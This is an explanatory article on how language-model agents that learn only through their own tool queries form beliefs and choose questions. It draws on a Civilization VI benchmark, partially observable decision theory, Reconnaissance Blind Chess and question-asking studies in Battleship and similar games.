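# Evaluating strategic agents that see the world only through their own queries

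## What does it mean for an agent to see only what it asks about?

Here, an AI agent is a language model that acts through software tools. The model writes a request to run a tool, a surrounding program runs it and returns the result as text, and the model reads that text before choosing its next step. Many agents get no continuous updates about their surroundings. For example, an agent that handles orders for a shop may learn that a customer has cancelled only if it calls the tool that returns the order's status. Its beliefs therefore depend on the questions it chose to ask, and nobody can judge its decisions fairly without knowing those questions.

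Strategy games are useful for studying this dependence because a researcher can log both the true state of the game and every question the agent asks about it. *CivBench* (Andrews, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2026) did this with Civilization VI, a commercial game in which players build civilisations over several hundred turns and compete in science, culture, religion, diplomacy and war.

### One turn of the game

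In the essay *I Gave an AI a Civilization to Run. It Built a Nuke* (2026), Liam Wilkinson, who connected the models to the game, reproduces part of turn 150 from a game in which the agent plays Poland. The agent calls a tool named `get_game_overview` and gets back four lines. They list the turn number, a score of 179, the treasury (628 gold, rising by 20 a turn), the output of science, culture and faith, the technology and civic under research, and the number of cities (three) and units (four). They don't include any positions or mention any other civilisation.

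The agent then calls `get_units`, which returns two archers, a warrior and a builder, each with coordinates and remaining moves. It also lists two nearby threats: a Sumerian man-at-arms two tiles away and a Sumerian horseman five tiles away. The man-at-arms is badly wounded, but its combat strength is 45, against 25 for the archers and 20 for the warrior. An agent that had stopped after the overview would have planned its turn without knowing that an enemy soldier stood near one of its cities. Neither the tool's name nor the description the agent reads mentions enemies. The description, which is reproduced on Glama, a directory of such tools, covers only the player's own units and their position, type, movement and health.

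A human player at the same moment sees a map of hexagonal tiles with moving figures, a minimap in the corner and banners that announce events. The man-at-arms is in view whether or not the player thought to look for it. Humans must open some screens themselves, such as the one that ranks all players by progress towards victory, so the difference is large but still one of degree.

### Terms

A *query-only agent* learns about its environment only from the answers to queries it chooses to make. Information can arrive only on request, which is called *pull*, or the environment can deliver it unasked, which is called *push*. The human's screen provides information mostly by push, while the model's tools provide it mostly by pull.

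The Civilization VI agent sees the game mostly, but not entirely, through its own queries. When it ends its turn, it also receives a report of what has changed. According to the project's documentation, as it appears on Glama's *civ6-mcp* page, that report covers damaged units, city growth, finished production and threats near the player's cities. Wilkinson therefore slightly overstates the role of `get_units` in calling it the only place where the agent learns of nearby danger. The documentation does not list rivals' progress towards victory as part of the report, and Andrews and colleagues state that the agent receives nothing about it without an explicit query.

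Information is *available* if some query would return it, and *retrieved* once the agent has made that query. Information about the man-at-arms was available from the start of turn 150, and the agent retrieved it with its second call. Andrews and colleagues built their environment around this distinction. They call it the *sensorium effect* when an agent misses available information because nothing prompted it to ask.

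An agent's *belief* is the set of probabilities it assigns to the possible states of what it cannot see. A language model does not normally write these probabilities down, so an observer has to infer them from the *trace*, the full record of the agent's tool calls, the answers it received and the text it wrote.

The *harness* is the software, tools, instructions and memory that connect a model to an environment. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that anyone who evaluates an agent is evaluating the harness and the model together. This matters especially for query-only agents because the harness determines which questions they can ask and how the answers are presented. Two harnesses could therefore give the same model very different pictures of the same game.

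### The decision process behind it

The standard mathematical model of acting without full sight is the partially observable Markov decision process. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, brought techniques for solving it from operations research into artificial intelligence. The world is in some state *s*, which the agent cannot see directly. The agent takes an action *a*. The state may change, and the agent receives an observation *o*, which usually leaves several states possible. The agent's belief *b* gives each of those states a probability, in the light of the history *h* of everything it has done and observed:

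*o* ~ O(*o* | *s*, *a*)  and  *b*(*s*) = P(*s* | *h*)

The first expression means that the probability of each observation depends on the state and the action. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) applies the same model to language-model agents. The agent's actions are mainly text, which may call a tool, and it chooses each action from the history because it cannot observe the state directly.

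The *a* inside O is the important symbol for a query-only agent, but it hardly matters in much work on reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from reward. In *Dynamic Observation Policies in Observation Cost-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, Bellinger, Crowley and Tamblyn (2023) observe that researchers generally assume the agent gets a free measurement of its environment at every step. They survey a growing body of work that drops this assumption, with applications such as medicine and planetary exploration, where measuring is expensive.

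That work treats observing as an explicit choice. In *Act-Then-Measure* (2023), every action is a pair ⟨*a*, *m*⟩. The control action *a* affects the environment, while the measurement choice *m*, either 1 (observe) or 0 (do not observe), affects only what the agent observes. *Active Measure Reinforcement Learning for Observation Cost Minimization* (2020) assigns a cost C(*m*) to each measurement, and the agent's goal is to maximise its rewards minus these costs. An agent that does not measure acts on its own estimate of the state, but its reward depends on the true state. A wrong estimate can therefore lower its reward even though nothing it has observed contradicts that estimate.

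A call to `get_victory_progress` in Civilization VI is a measurement of this kind because it doesn't change the game. An order to move an archer is a control action. The game is harder than the textbook version in two ways. First, the agent has to choose among 27 query tools, many of which need further details such as which city or tile, rather than simply decide whether to look. Second, no query removes all uncertainty. *Scientific Discovery and the Cost of Measurement* (2021) assumes that the agent can always pay to see the full state, and attributes its uncertainty to its own decision to save money. In Civilization VI, only part of the agent's uncertainty comes from its own choices.

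A query costs no gold and does not end the turn, but as Andrews and colleagues note, it uses time and context, the limited amount of text that a model can take into account at once. Every agent therefore has to choose what to ask. The map has about 4,000 tiles, and the tool that describes terrain reaches at most four tiles from a chosen centre, an area of 61 tiles. Reading the whole map would take at least 66 calls, and some of the results would be out of date a turn later. Some important questions need only one call, such as `get_victory_progress`, which returns the standing of every civilisation on all six routes to victory.

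### Hidden, unreachable or unasked

An agent can be ignorant of a fact for three possible reasons, and the resulting bad move may look the same in each case.

The game may hide the fact from everyone. Civilization VI covers unexplored and unobserved land in fog of war and does not reveal what rivals intend, so a human player would not know these things either. According to their documentation, the tools work through the game's own rule-enforcing interfaces, without cheats. Their output labels tiles under fog as [fog], so the agent can distinguish land it has not seen from empty land. A sample report on Babylon lists two cities by name and four more as being in fog.

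The tools may be unable to return the fact. A human notices movement on the minimap at a glance, whereas the agent would have to compare the answers to two separate calls. If no tool puts a feature of the screen into text, the agent cannot get it through any ordinary query. However, Glama's list of tools includes `run_lua`, an "advanced escape hatch" that lets the agent run its own code inside the game, so a resourceful agent might retrieve things that the ordinary tools leave out.

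The agent may also lack information because it did not ask for it. This is the only case in which the gap reflects what the agent did, and even then its instructions may have contributed. Andrews and colleagues distinguish information that is unavailable from information that is available but not retrieved, which is enough for counting missed queries. A comparison with human players needs the finer division, because the fog also hides information from humans, but they do not use the agent's tools.

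### How CivBench works

CivBench connects a model to Civilization VI through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for giving language models access to tools. It offers 76 tools. Of these, 27 query the game state, and others move units, run cities, conduct diplomacy, set research and policy, manage religion, end turns or load saved games. (An unrelated benchmark of the same name, *CivBench* by Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), uses Civilization V. It is a case of push, because the model receives a structured report every turn that includes victory progress.)

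Andrews and colleagues use a set of 37 functions, which they call the narration layer, to turn raw game data into readable text for the model. The layer follows fixed rules and contains no language model, so the same query in the same state always returns the same words. It also does some of the interpreting for the agent when the agent makes a query. For example, a unit's entry lists the targets it can attack, and the report on a rival with 1.6 times the agent's military strength includes the flag "MUCH STRONGER".

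Every model also receives the same *playbook*, a written guide of more than 200 lines that the developers refined over ten games. It includes the warning "You only know what you explicitly query." It sets targets for growth, such as four or five cities by turn 100, and recommends checking diplomacy, the spread of religion, and all six types of victory every 20 turns, including victory types the agent is not pursuing. (The description of the victory tool suggests every 20 to 30 turns.) Earlier versions gave hard rules, such as spending any gold above 500 before ending the turn. The developers softened these into advice, so a model in the reported runs could skip a check without breaking a rule.

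The agent must fill in a diary with five fields to end a turn: *tactical* for what happened, *strategic* for how it stands against its rivals, *tooling* for any trouble with the tools, *planning* for concrete actions over the next five to ten turns, and *hypothesis* for predictions. In a sample turn that Andrews and colleagues print, the agent is playing Scythia and has just shot at a barbarian near its settler. It plans to finish the barbarian off next turn and found a city on a named tile the turn after, and it predicts that Babylon will probably offer friendship. The diary serves as memory in games too long for a model to hold in context, and it gives researchers a dated record of what the agent expected and intended. The agent writes each entry before its rivals move, so their replies appear in the following entry at the earliest. Once its notes have dropped out of context, the agent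 sees them again only if it calls `get_diary`.

In each game, one model plays up to 330 turns against Civilization VI's built-in computer opponents. There are three scenarios, each with a fixed map and fixed random seeds.

| Scenario | Map | Difficulty | Purpose | Reported runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ground Control | One continent, standard size | Prince | Baseline competence | 19 |
| Snowflake | Six-armed, small | King | Military victory only | 4 |
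| Cry Havoc | One continent, tiny | Immortal | Stress test at a severe disadvantage | None |

The 23 reported runs date from 2 to 18 April 2026 and cover four model families. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 each played six games on Ground Control and two on Snowflake. Gemini 3.1 Pro played six games and Kimi-K2.5 played one, all on Ground Control. A full game took two to eight hours and cost roughly $31 to $229 in fees, which helps explain why there are so few runs.

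Andrews and colleagues included a run only if it used the agreed versions of the scenario, playbook and harness, reached a natural end or the turn limit, and left complete logs. The description of the public dataset on Hugging Face, a site that hosts models and data, gives different criteria: at least ten turns, no reloading of saved games to escape a bad result, and no failed launch. The two sets of criteria may not select the same runs, so anyone who reanalyses the data should check that it contains 23 runs. For each run, the dataset includes the game state at each turn, every tool call and the agent's diary, so a researcher can compare what was true on a given turn with what the agent had looked up by then.

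## How do an agent's beliefs come to depend on what it asks?

An agent that looks up its rivals' standings on turn 100 and does not look again still needs a belief about them on turn 175. That belief should depend on what the last answer ruled out and how much the world has probably changed since. Probability theory accounts for these in two separate steps.

### Updating on a chosen query

Suppose the agent holds a belief *b*, takes an action *a* (which may be a query) and receives an answer *o*. Chattopadhayay and Halder (2026), in *Belief-State Engine*, set out the standard update. The agent first predicts how the world may have moved on, using T(*s′* | *s*, *a*), the probability that state *s* turns into state *s′*. It then corrects the prediction in the light of the answer:

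prediction: *b̄*(*s′*) = Σ T(*s′* | *s*, *a*) *b*(*s*), summed over all states *s*

correction: *b′*(*s′*) = O(*o* | *s′*, *a*) *b̄*(*s′*) / P(*o*)

The correction is Bayes' rule, which multiplies the probability of each state by the chance of getting this answer in that state. It then divides each product by P(*o*), the sum of the products over all states, so that the new probabilities add up to one.

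If a query would return the same answer in every state, the correction step changes nothing. An agent can call `get_units` every turn and learn nothing about a spaceship on another continent. If it makes no relevant query, only the prediction step applies. Chattopadhayay and Halder accidentally left the prediction step out of the first version of their algorithm, and point out that the resulting beliefs are wrong whenever the state can change.

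### How information ages

Take a rival that may at some point start a bid for victory. Suppose that a bid starts with probability 1% on each turn, that it continues once started, and that the agent's last check showed none. There is still no bid after *n* turns only if *n* turns in a row have passed without a start, which has probability 0.99ⁿ. So the agent should believe:

P(bid) = 1 − 0.99ⁿ

This gives 5% after 5 turns, 18% after 20 and 53% after 75. An agent that treats its last reading as current keeps its estimate at 0%, because the reading was correct when the agent made it and nothing the agent has seen since contradicts it. The 1% rate is only an assumption, and in a real game it would probably rise as civilisations develop, but any rate above zero makes the probability grow over time.

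Silence can be evidence only under push, where the game announces events without being asked. If the game would have announced nine out of ten bids by turn 20, hearing nothing would cut the probability of a bid from 18% to about 2%. Under pull, an agent that doesn't ask hears nothing whether or not there is a bid, so silence should not reassure it. Victory progress in CivBench works this way.

Language models don't reliably allow for the age of information they have looked up. In *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind*, Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2025) assembled 1,864 conversations in which a user asks a question that depends on something the assistant looked up earlier. They varied the time between the lookup and the question, and the subjects ranged from archive records to stock prices. At least five people judged whether the assistant should look again or answer from what it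 had. The researchers kept the 3,016 cases in which these judges clearly preferred one option, and scored models so that guessing would earn 50%.

Without timestamps, the models could not tell how long the gap was and did about as well as guessing. With a timestamp on every message, no model scored above 65%. Instructions in the prompt helped most models only a little, while further training on the task looked more promising. The scores measure agreement with people, not whether the information had changed, and the models date from 2025 or earlier. A Civilization agent has an advantage over these assistants because it can get the turn number from `get_game_overview` and work out the gap if it knows when it last checked.

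A stored fact can also go out of date because of news about something else. In *STALE*, Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026) give the example of a user who cycles to work and months later mentions a broken leg. The second message doesn't mention cycling, but an assistant should stop planning bicycle commutes. They wrote 400 scenarios like this and placed them in long conversations. For each one, they asked models whether the old fact still held, then made one request that wrongly assumed it did and another that a model could answer well only by noticing the change. The best model got 55.2% of the 1,200 answers right.

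In these tests, the new information was already in the conversation, so asking more questions would not have helped. In Civilization VI, an agent that sees a rival's new spaceport should likewise revise an old diary note that the rival is pursuing a cultural victory.

### Why a wrong belief can last

Experience usually corrects an agent's wrong beliefs eventually, but it may not when those beliefs determine what the agent sees.

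Drew Fudenberg and David Levine described this situation for games in *Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (1993). In a Nash equilibrium, the standard solution concept of game theory, each player's strategy is the best reply to what the others would really do. In a self-confirming equilibrium, it is the best reply to what that player *believes* they would do. These beliefs must fit everything the player observes, but they can be wrong about situations that never arise.

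Suppose an agent can offer a rival an alliance. Without an offer, both get 0. If the rival accepts, both gain 2, and if it refuses, the agent loses 1 and the rival gets 0. An agent that believes the rival will accept with probability *p* expects 2*p* − (1 − *p*) = 3*p* − 1 from making the offer, so it offers only if *p* is above one third. The rival would accept, because 2 is better than 0. But the agent puts *p* at 20%, expects to lose 0.4 and makes no offer. It gets 0, as it expected, and can go on like this indefinitely. This is not a Nash equilibrium, because an agent that knew how the rival would respond would make the offer.

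Failing to check on a rival's bid for victory is similar, except that the error eventually becomes apparent. An agent that considers a rival harmless, and so never checks on it, may see the same uneventful turns whether it is right or wrong. If it is wrong, it gets the evidence only when the rival wins, and can then use it only in later games, provided it carries the lesson over.

An agent can also get stuck even if it updates correctly at every step. Economists study this in *bandit problems*, named after slot machines, in which an agent repeatedly picks one of several options and sees only the payoff of the one it picked. Suppose a safe option always pays 0.5 and a risky option pays either 1 or 0. The agent thinks the chance of a 1 is equally likely to be 80% or 30%. The risky option therefore has an expected payoff of 0.55, so the agent tries it.

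Suppose the true chance is 80%. The first try still pays nothing one time in five. Bayes' rule then lowers the probability of the good case from 50% to 22%:

(0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.7) = 0.22

The risky option now looks worth 0.41. An agent that cares only about its next payoff returns to the safe option, where it learns nothing about the risky one, so it never switches back. This is called *incomplete learning*. An agent that plans ahead will accept some losses to learn more. But if it values early rewards above later ones, a long enough run of bad luck will make it abandon the risky option too, so it can still settle on the wrong one.

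Queries that use up time and context carry the same risk, since a few empty answers make the next check look less worthwhile. Unlike the fixed odds in the bandit example, a rival's plans can change, so a Bayesian agent becomes less sure of an old answer and eventually has reason to ask again. If the benefit of catching a bid is 20 times the burden of a check, checking is worthwhile once the probability of a bid passes 5%. In the earlier example, that happens on the sixth turn. An agent whose estimate stays at 0% never reaches that point, so its error removes its reason to make the query that would correct it.

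### Reconnaissance Blind Chess

Civilization VI is too large for anyone to list every state that fits what an agent has seen. Reconnaissance Blind Chess, which the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory created, is small enough for programs to attempt a nearly complete list. The pieces start and move as in ordinary chess, but neither player can see the other's pieces. Before each move, a player chooses a 3-by-3 patch of the board and privately learns what is on it. A computer referee also reports where captures happen and where the player's own piece ends up after a move. There is no check or checkmate, and a player normally wins by capturing the enemy king.

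Looking at a patch is a pure query. It does not change the board, and the opponent never learns which patch the player chose. Each player gets one look per turn, so a player who looks at one patch cannot look at another that turn.

A player's *information set* contains every position that fits what the player has observed so far. White can open with any of 20 moves or pass, so Black begins with 21 possible positions. Suppose Black looks at the patch from d2 to f4. This would reveal seven of White's possible moves: six by the pawns on those files and one by a knight. If nothing there has changed, 14 positions remain. White's next hidden move turns each of these into many more, and Black's next look can rule out some of them.

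Black could instead look at the patch from f1 to h3, which would identify eight of the 21 possibilities. A program that only counts positions would choose this patch. A program that assumes its opponent plays good chess might choose the first patch, because it covers the popular d-pawn and e-pawn openings.

*On the Complexity of Reconnaissance Blind Chess* (Markowitz, Gardner and Llorens, 2019) compares two programs that follow these two approaches, MHTBot and PredictorBot. Both keep a list of all possible positions. MHTBot chooses the patch that will leave the fewest positions on average, treating them all as equally likely. PredictorBot looks where Stockfish, a strong chess program, would expect the opponent to move. PredictorBot won 45 of their 50 games, but it was much worse than MHTBot at keeping its list short against opponents that did not play like Stockfish, because its choice of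 where to look relied on its assumptions about the opponent. Since it still kept every possible position on its list, wrong predictions left it uncertain about the position but did not make it confident in a false one.

### What the opponent may have seen

MHTBot faced an average of 181 possible positions before each look, counting only where the opponent's pieces might be. A good player also has to consider what the opponent knows. A player who assumes the opponent sees everything will never try a surprise attack, while one who assumes the opponent sees nothing will take reckless risks.

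Each turn, the opponent looks at one of 36 patches and never reveals which. After *n* turns there are 36ⁿ possible sequences of looks, or about 78 billion after seven. Including them raises the average number of possible states from 181 to about 10⁶⁸. This figure is rough because it counts sequences separately even when the opponent would learn the same thing from them, and because the longest games dominate the average. In two-player Texas Hold 'Em poker, including the opponent's knowledge adds nothing to the average of 1,083 possible states, because both players know which cards are public and which are private.

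This uncertainty can be valuable. *Deep Synoptic Monte Carlo Planning in Reconnaissance Blind Chess* (Clark, 2021) describes a game that Clark's program Penumbra played on its way to winning the 2020 competition. Penumbra moved its queen to a square where an enemy rook could have captured it. The opponent looked at the wrong patch and could narrow the queen's location only to 25 squares. Penumbra captured the king on the next turn.

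### Where the programs looked

The size of an information set depends heavily on when it is measured. Clark replayed 98,000 past games and found the largest information set in each, with a median of 4,869 positions. Gardner, Perrotta and colleagues (2023), in *The Machine Reconnaissance Blind Chess Tournament of NeurIPS 2022*, instead counted the positions left after each look, which gives far smaller numbers. Their tournament had 18 programs and 9,180 games. The following selection shows how differently the programs chose where to look.

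| Program | Rank | Median positions after looking | How it chose a patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| StrangeFish2 | 1 | 32 | Best expected result for the current turn |
| ROOKie | 5 | 29 | Most expected agreement among the remaining positions about the next move |
| Oracle | 6 | 16 | Possible threats to the king, otherwise fewest remaining positions |
| trout | 11 | 214 | Recent or expected captures, otherwise at random away from its own pieces |
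| GarrisonNRL | 13 | 46 | Squares that many valuable enemy pieces might move to |

Clark found that players tended to win less often as their information sets grew. But the 2022 winner had twice as many possible positions left as Oracle, which came sixth. SomeRegret had the lowest median number of positions left, 13, and came tenth, though forfeited games lowered its rating. Gardner and colleagues conclude that reducing uncertainty is not enough, and that a program must also consider what it will do with the answer. Measures such as expected information gain, the number of bits of uncertainty a question should remove, therefore capture only part of what makes a question good.

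The program trout closely resembles the agent that treats its last reading as current. It keeps a single picture of the board, made from the latest observation of each square. Its poor result cannot be attributed to that alone, because it also chose where to look mostly at random.

The number of possible positions is an imperfect measure of uncertainty, because ten positions can leave less doubt than two if one of the ten has a probability of 99%. In *Neural Network-based Information Set Weighting for Playing Reconnaissance Blind Chess*, Bertram, Fürnkranz and Müller (2024) trained a neural network on past games to estimate how likely each position was. Their program scored a move by its value in each position, weighted by that probability, and reached fifth place on the public leaderboard.

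They also show why a player should not simply choose the best move for the likeliest position. Suppose an enemy knight threatens the king from one of two squares, with equal probability. Capturing on either square wins if the knight is there and loses otherwise, so its average value is 0 on a scale from −1 to 1. Moving the king to safety is worth 0.99 in both cases, so it is the best move for a player who does not know where the knight is, even though capturing on the correct square would be worth 1.

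In 2022 nobody knew a practical way to play the game that opponents could not exploit. The main later advance came in a related game, Fog of War chess, in which players see the squares their pieces can move to. *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2025) introduced Obscuro, the first program to play it at a superhuman level. Obscuro scored 85.1% over 1,000 games against the previous best program. Information sets in this game can grow from hundreds of positions to millions and shrink back within a few moves. Obscuro keeps the full list of positions but reasons about a random sample of at most a few hundred at a time.

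In Fog of War chess, the game Obscuro plays, what players see depends on where their pieces stand, so they cannot secretly look at a patch of the board of their choice. Players of Reconnaissance Blind Chess can, and Gardner and colleagues considered an earlier version of Obscuro's search method impractical for that game because the number of possible sequences of private looks grows too fast.

### Keeping a belief for a language model

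A language-model agent usually relies on written notes for memory. Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Belief Memory* that such notes cause a form of incomplete learning. For example, an agent whose requests to an online service time out several times may write down that the service has failed. It then avoids the service and never discovers that the problem was temporary.

BeliefMem stores several possible explanations, each with its own probability, and shows them to the agent together. New evidence of strength Δ raises the probability of an explanation from *p* to 1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − Δ), up to a limit of 0.99. For example, evidence of strength 0.5 raises 0.7 to 0.85. Evidence for a competing explanation reduces the probability to 0.25. These probabilities are better read as confidence scores, because a language model estimates the strength of the evidence and the probabilities of competing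 explanations need not add up to one.

Liao and colleagues tested BeliefMem on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks. The agent completed 58.7% of tasks with all of its stored experience and 59.9% with half of it. The next best memory system, ReadAgent, completed 54.0%, and an agent without memory completed 22.4%. When the researchers planted false conclusions in its memory, BeliefMem corrected them almost twice as often as a version that stored single conclusions.

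Removing the probabilities from BeliefMem lowered its success rate to 28.7%. That drop probably overstates the value of storing uncertainty, since ReadAgent does much better without stored probabilities. BeliefMem also handles ageing only in part, because an old entry becomes less likely to appear in the agent's context but keeps the same probability. For example, a note that gives 90% to "no bid for victory" would still give 90% after 75 turns.

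Chattopadhayay and Halder have a separate program apply both steps of the Bayesian update and give the language model only the resulting probabilities. They tested this with GPT-4o, a 2024 model, on a classic puzzle with a tiger behind one of two doors. Opening the safe door earns 10 points, and opening the other loses 100. Listening deducts 1 point and indicates the correct side 85% of the time. After one reading, opening the door more likely to be safe is worth 8.5 − 15 = −6.5 points on average. A second reading that agrees with the first raises the probability to 97% and makes opening that door worth about +6.7, so listening again is worthwhile.

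With the exact probabilities, the model listened 1.45 times on average and chose the safe door in 38 of 40 games. It chose the safe door in 32 of 40 games both when it saw only the latest reading and when it kept its own belief in ordinary words, and in both conditions it always opened a door immediately. The result for beliefs in words is hard to interpret because the average recorded uncertainty was exactly that of a coin toss, the same value the researchers assigned to any text without usable probabilities.

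The tiger puzzle does not test ageing either, because the tiger stays put while the agent listens, so removing the prediction step made no clear difference. On a larger task, attacking a simulated network with 64 possible hidden states, the three methods' scores differed too little to distinguish from chance. The approach also needs exact probabilities for how the world changes and what each query will return, which nobody has for Civilization VI.

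A correct entry in memory helps only if the agent uses it. *When Does Memory Help?* (2026) examined 55 episodes in which the memory system had shown the agent the correct, most recent value. The agent acted on it in 30 of them, and improving memory search barely changed that share.

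## How good are an agent's questions compared with the best it could ask?

Judging an agent's questions requires a way to score them and a best possible score for comparison. Information theory provides both for games small enough that a computer can work out what each answer would rule out.

### Measuring a question in bits

An agent that faces *N* equally likely possibilities has log₂ *N* bits of uncertainty. Eight possibilities make 3 bits, and an answer that halves the list removes one bit. *Expected information gain* (EIG) is the number of bits a question should remove on average, given what the agent currently believes. For a yes/no question that always gets a correct answer, it depends only on *p*, the probability of a yes:

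EIG = H(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

A yes/no question yields at most 1 bit of information on average, which happens when yes and no are equally likely. A question with a 10% chance of a yes yields 0.47 bits. Suppose a ship is equally likely to be in any of ten places and the agent asks about one of them. A yes removes all 3.32 bits of uncertainty but comes only one time in ten, while a no leaves nine places and removes 0.15 bits. The average is 0.1 × 3.32 + 0.9 × 0.15 = 0.47 bits.

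Wrong answers lower these figures. If a fraction ε of answers is wrong, the agent hears a yes with probability ε + (1 − 2ε)*p*, and

EIG = H(ε + (1 − 2ε)*p*) − H(ε)

The subtracted term is the uncertainty from the errors alone. If a tenth of answers are wrong, the even question yields 0.53 bits instead of 1, and the 10% question yields 0.21 bits.

### Collaborative Battleship

*Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?* (Grand, Pepe and colleagues, 2025) used this formula to score players of a two-person version of Battleship. Four ships are hidden on an 8-by-8 grid, in one of about a billion possible arrangements. The Captain sees only the tiles revealed so far and on each turn either shoots at a tile or asks a question in ordinary language. The Spotter sees the whole board but can only answer yes or no. The Captain has 40 shots and 15 questions.

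A Captain can ask only yes-or-no questions, so it can't ask where all the ships are. *Loose LIPS Sink Ships* (Grand, Pepe and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study with smaller boards, allowed any question with a one-word answer. People's questions averaged 1.27 bits and the best reached 3.61, because a question like "Where is the ship's top-left corner?" has many possible answers.

To score a question, the researchers have a language model translate it into a short Python program that takes a board and returns yes or no. Their software runs the program on a large sample of boards that fit what the Captain has seen, and *p* is the share of boards for which it returns yes. After the Spotter answers, the software updates the probability of each board by Bayes' rule, assuming that a tenth of answers are wrong (ε = 0.1). The translation is sometimes wrong. One program that Grand and colleagues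 print as an example checks column 5 when the question is about row E. The assumed error rate has to cover these translation errors as well as the Spotter's own mistakes.

The researchers first had 42 people play 126 games in pairs, taking turns as Captain and Spotter. Three language models then played as Captain, each for 54 games per condition, with GPT-5 always as Spotter. The three were Llama 4 Scout, which is small and cheap; GPT-4o; and GPT-5, the only one trained to reason at length. Without help, the two weaker models often asked questions whose answers they could already have worked out. These made up 18.5% of Llama 4 Scout's questions and 14.6% of GPT-4o's, compared with 3% of people's.

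Grand and colleagues then gave the models three aids based on the sampled boards. With the asking aid, the model proposes up to ten questions and the software picks the one with the highest EIG. The shooting aid fires at the tile most likely to contain a ship. The choosing aid estimates how likely the next shot would be to hit if the Captain asked a question first. The Captain asks if 95% of that chance is higher than the chance of a hit now. For example, if the best shot has a 50% chance now and would have a 60% chance on average after the answer, the Captain asks, because 95% of 60% is 57%, which is more than 50%.

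The targeting score in the table combines the share of shots that hit with the share of ship tiles found, and 1 is perfect.

| Captain | Questions per game | EIG per question (at most 0.53) | Questions with zero EIG | Targeting score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 8.2 | 0.35 | 2.8% | 0.615 |
| Program that never asks | 0 | – | – | 0.614 |
| Llama 4 Scout alone | 14.9 | 0.24 | 18.5% | 0.367 |
| with asking aid | 14.8 | 0.47 | 0.2% | 0.393 |
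| with shooting aid | 14.3 | 0.27 | 14.6% | 0.685 |
| with both | 13.9 | 0.48 | 0.1% | 0.741 |
| with all three | 15.0 | 0.49 | 0% | 0.764 |
| GPT-4o alone | 14.1 | 0.30 | 14.6% | 0.450 |
| with asking aid | 14.3 | 0.48 | 1.2% | 0.471 |
| with shooting aid | 12.0 | 0.35 | 6.2% | 0.727 |
| with both | 11.6 | 0.50 | 0.3% | 0.753 |
| with all three | 15.0 | 0.51 | 0% | 0.782 |
| GPT-5 alone | 8.0 | 0.47 | 0.2% | 0.716 |
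| with asking and shooting aids | 7.2 | 0.50 | 0% | 0.722 |

### Better questions or better use of the answers?

Llama 4 Scout and GPT-4o were mainly bad at turning what they knew into a good shot. The asking aid nearly doubled the information in Llama 4 Scout's questions but hardly improved its play. The shooting aid raised its score from 0.367 to 0.685 while barely changing its questions. GPT-4o shows the same pattern.

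The program that never asks questions shoots at the likeliest tile given the tiles already revealed. It does as well as people and far better than GPT-4o, which asks 14 questions. Llama 4 Scout could therefore have got 0.247 of the 0.318 it gained from the shooting aid without asking any questions. The answers to its own mediocre questions added the other 0.071. Better questions added a further 0.056, and choosing well between asking and shooting added 0.023.

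GPT-5 did not improve significantly with the asking and shooting aids. Grand and colleagues suggest that the model may already do something similar in its own reasoning. They did not test it with the choosing aid because of the expense.

With all three aids, Llama 4 Scout's win rate rose from 8% to 82% against people and from 0% to 67% against GPT-5. Its 54 games cost $1.44 in fees, compared with $143.83 for GPT-5 without the aids. The researchers compared separate games on the same board and gave the win to whichever Captain sank every ship in fewer shots. The number of questions asked did not affect who won, and the aided Llama 4 Scout used nearly all of its 15 questions while GPT-5 used about eight. A rule that penalized questions would narrow Llama 4 Scout's lead over GPT-5.

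The aids also helped in *Guess Who?*, where a player has eight yes/no questions to identify one of 100 characters and then a single guess. Llama 4 Scout succeeded in 30% of games alone, 45% with the asking aid, 55% with the aid for the final guess and 72% with both. GPT-4o succeeded in 62% alone, 73% with the asking aid, 67% with the final-guess aid and 90% with both. Better questions seem to have helped GPT-4o more than better use of the answers, which is the reverse of the Battleship result, but the difference between 73% and 67% is only about four games in 60.

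### Other small environments

All the models in that study date from 2025 or earlier. *CA-BED* (2026) tests a related method on newer ones, GPT-5.4-nano and Gemini-3.1-flash-lite, in the game *20 Questions*. Selecting questions by Bayesian calculation still helped, and the paper concludes that it helps weaker questioners most. Both are the small, cheap models in their families, so the result is only weak evidence about the strongest models of late 2026.

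An agent finds good questions much more easily when it can see which possibilities remain. In *Do Reasoning Models Ask Better Questions?* (Pedrozo, Soares and de Oliveira, 2026), models had to identify one of 40 large cities with up to 30 yes/no questions. Before each question, the model saw either an updated list of the remaining cities, which is a kind of help a Civilization agent never gets, or only the conversation so far. Without step-by-step reasoning, Qwen3-30B found the city in every game with the list but in only 10% of games without it, and its average information gain fell from 0.70 to 0.14 bits per question. The reasoning version of the model still found the city in 93% of games without the list.

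Pedrozo and colleagues also extracted the questions that two reasoning models considered before settling on one. The models asked the best of these on only 19% to 36% of turns. These figures probably understate the models' judgement, because the researchers scored each question by what the true city's answer would have eliminated, so a lucky guess at the right city scores higher than a sound question that halves the list. When the models could see the list, their best candidates averaged 1.1 and 1.4 bits, which is more than any yes/no question can be *expected* to yield.

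Irrelevant options also hurt performance. In *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026), adding 20 of them to the easiest setting lowered Qwen3.5-27B's final accuracy from 75% to 71% and increased the number of turns it took from 3.2 to 5.0. The accuracy of the much smaller Qwen3-4B fell from 50% to 43%.

Training can teach a model to ask well, at least within one kind of task. In *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe*, Li, Chang and Garcia (2026) wrote a Bayesian program that always asks the question with the highest EIG, and trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small 2024 model, to imitate it. The model's success rate on a puzzle about hidden logic circuits rose from 0% to 93%. In a word-guessing game, it needed 3.4 attempts instead of 32. In the third task, the model had to recommend a film after asking a simulated user to compare pairs of other films. A model trained only on the program's questions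 and final choices gathered plenty of information but recommended poorly. It did much better when it also learned to write down the program's beliefs before each step. None of these gains carried over to a kind of task absent from the training.

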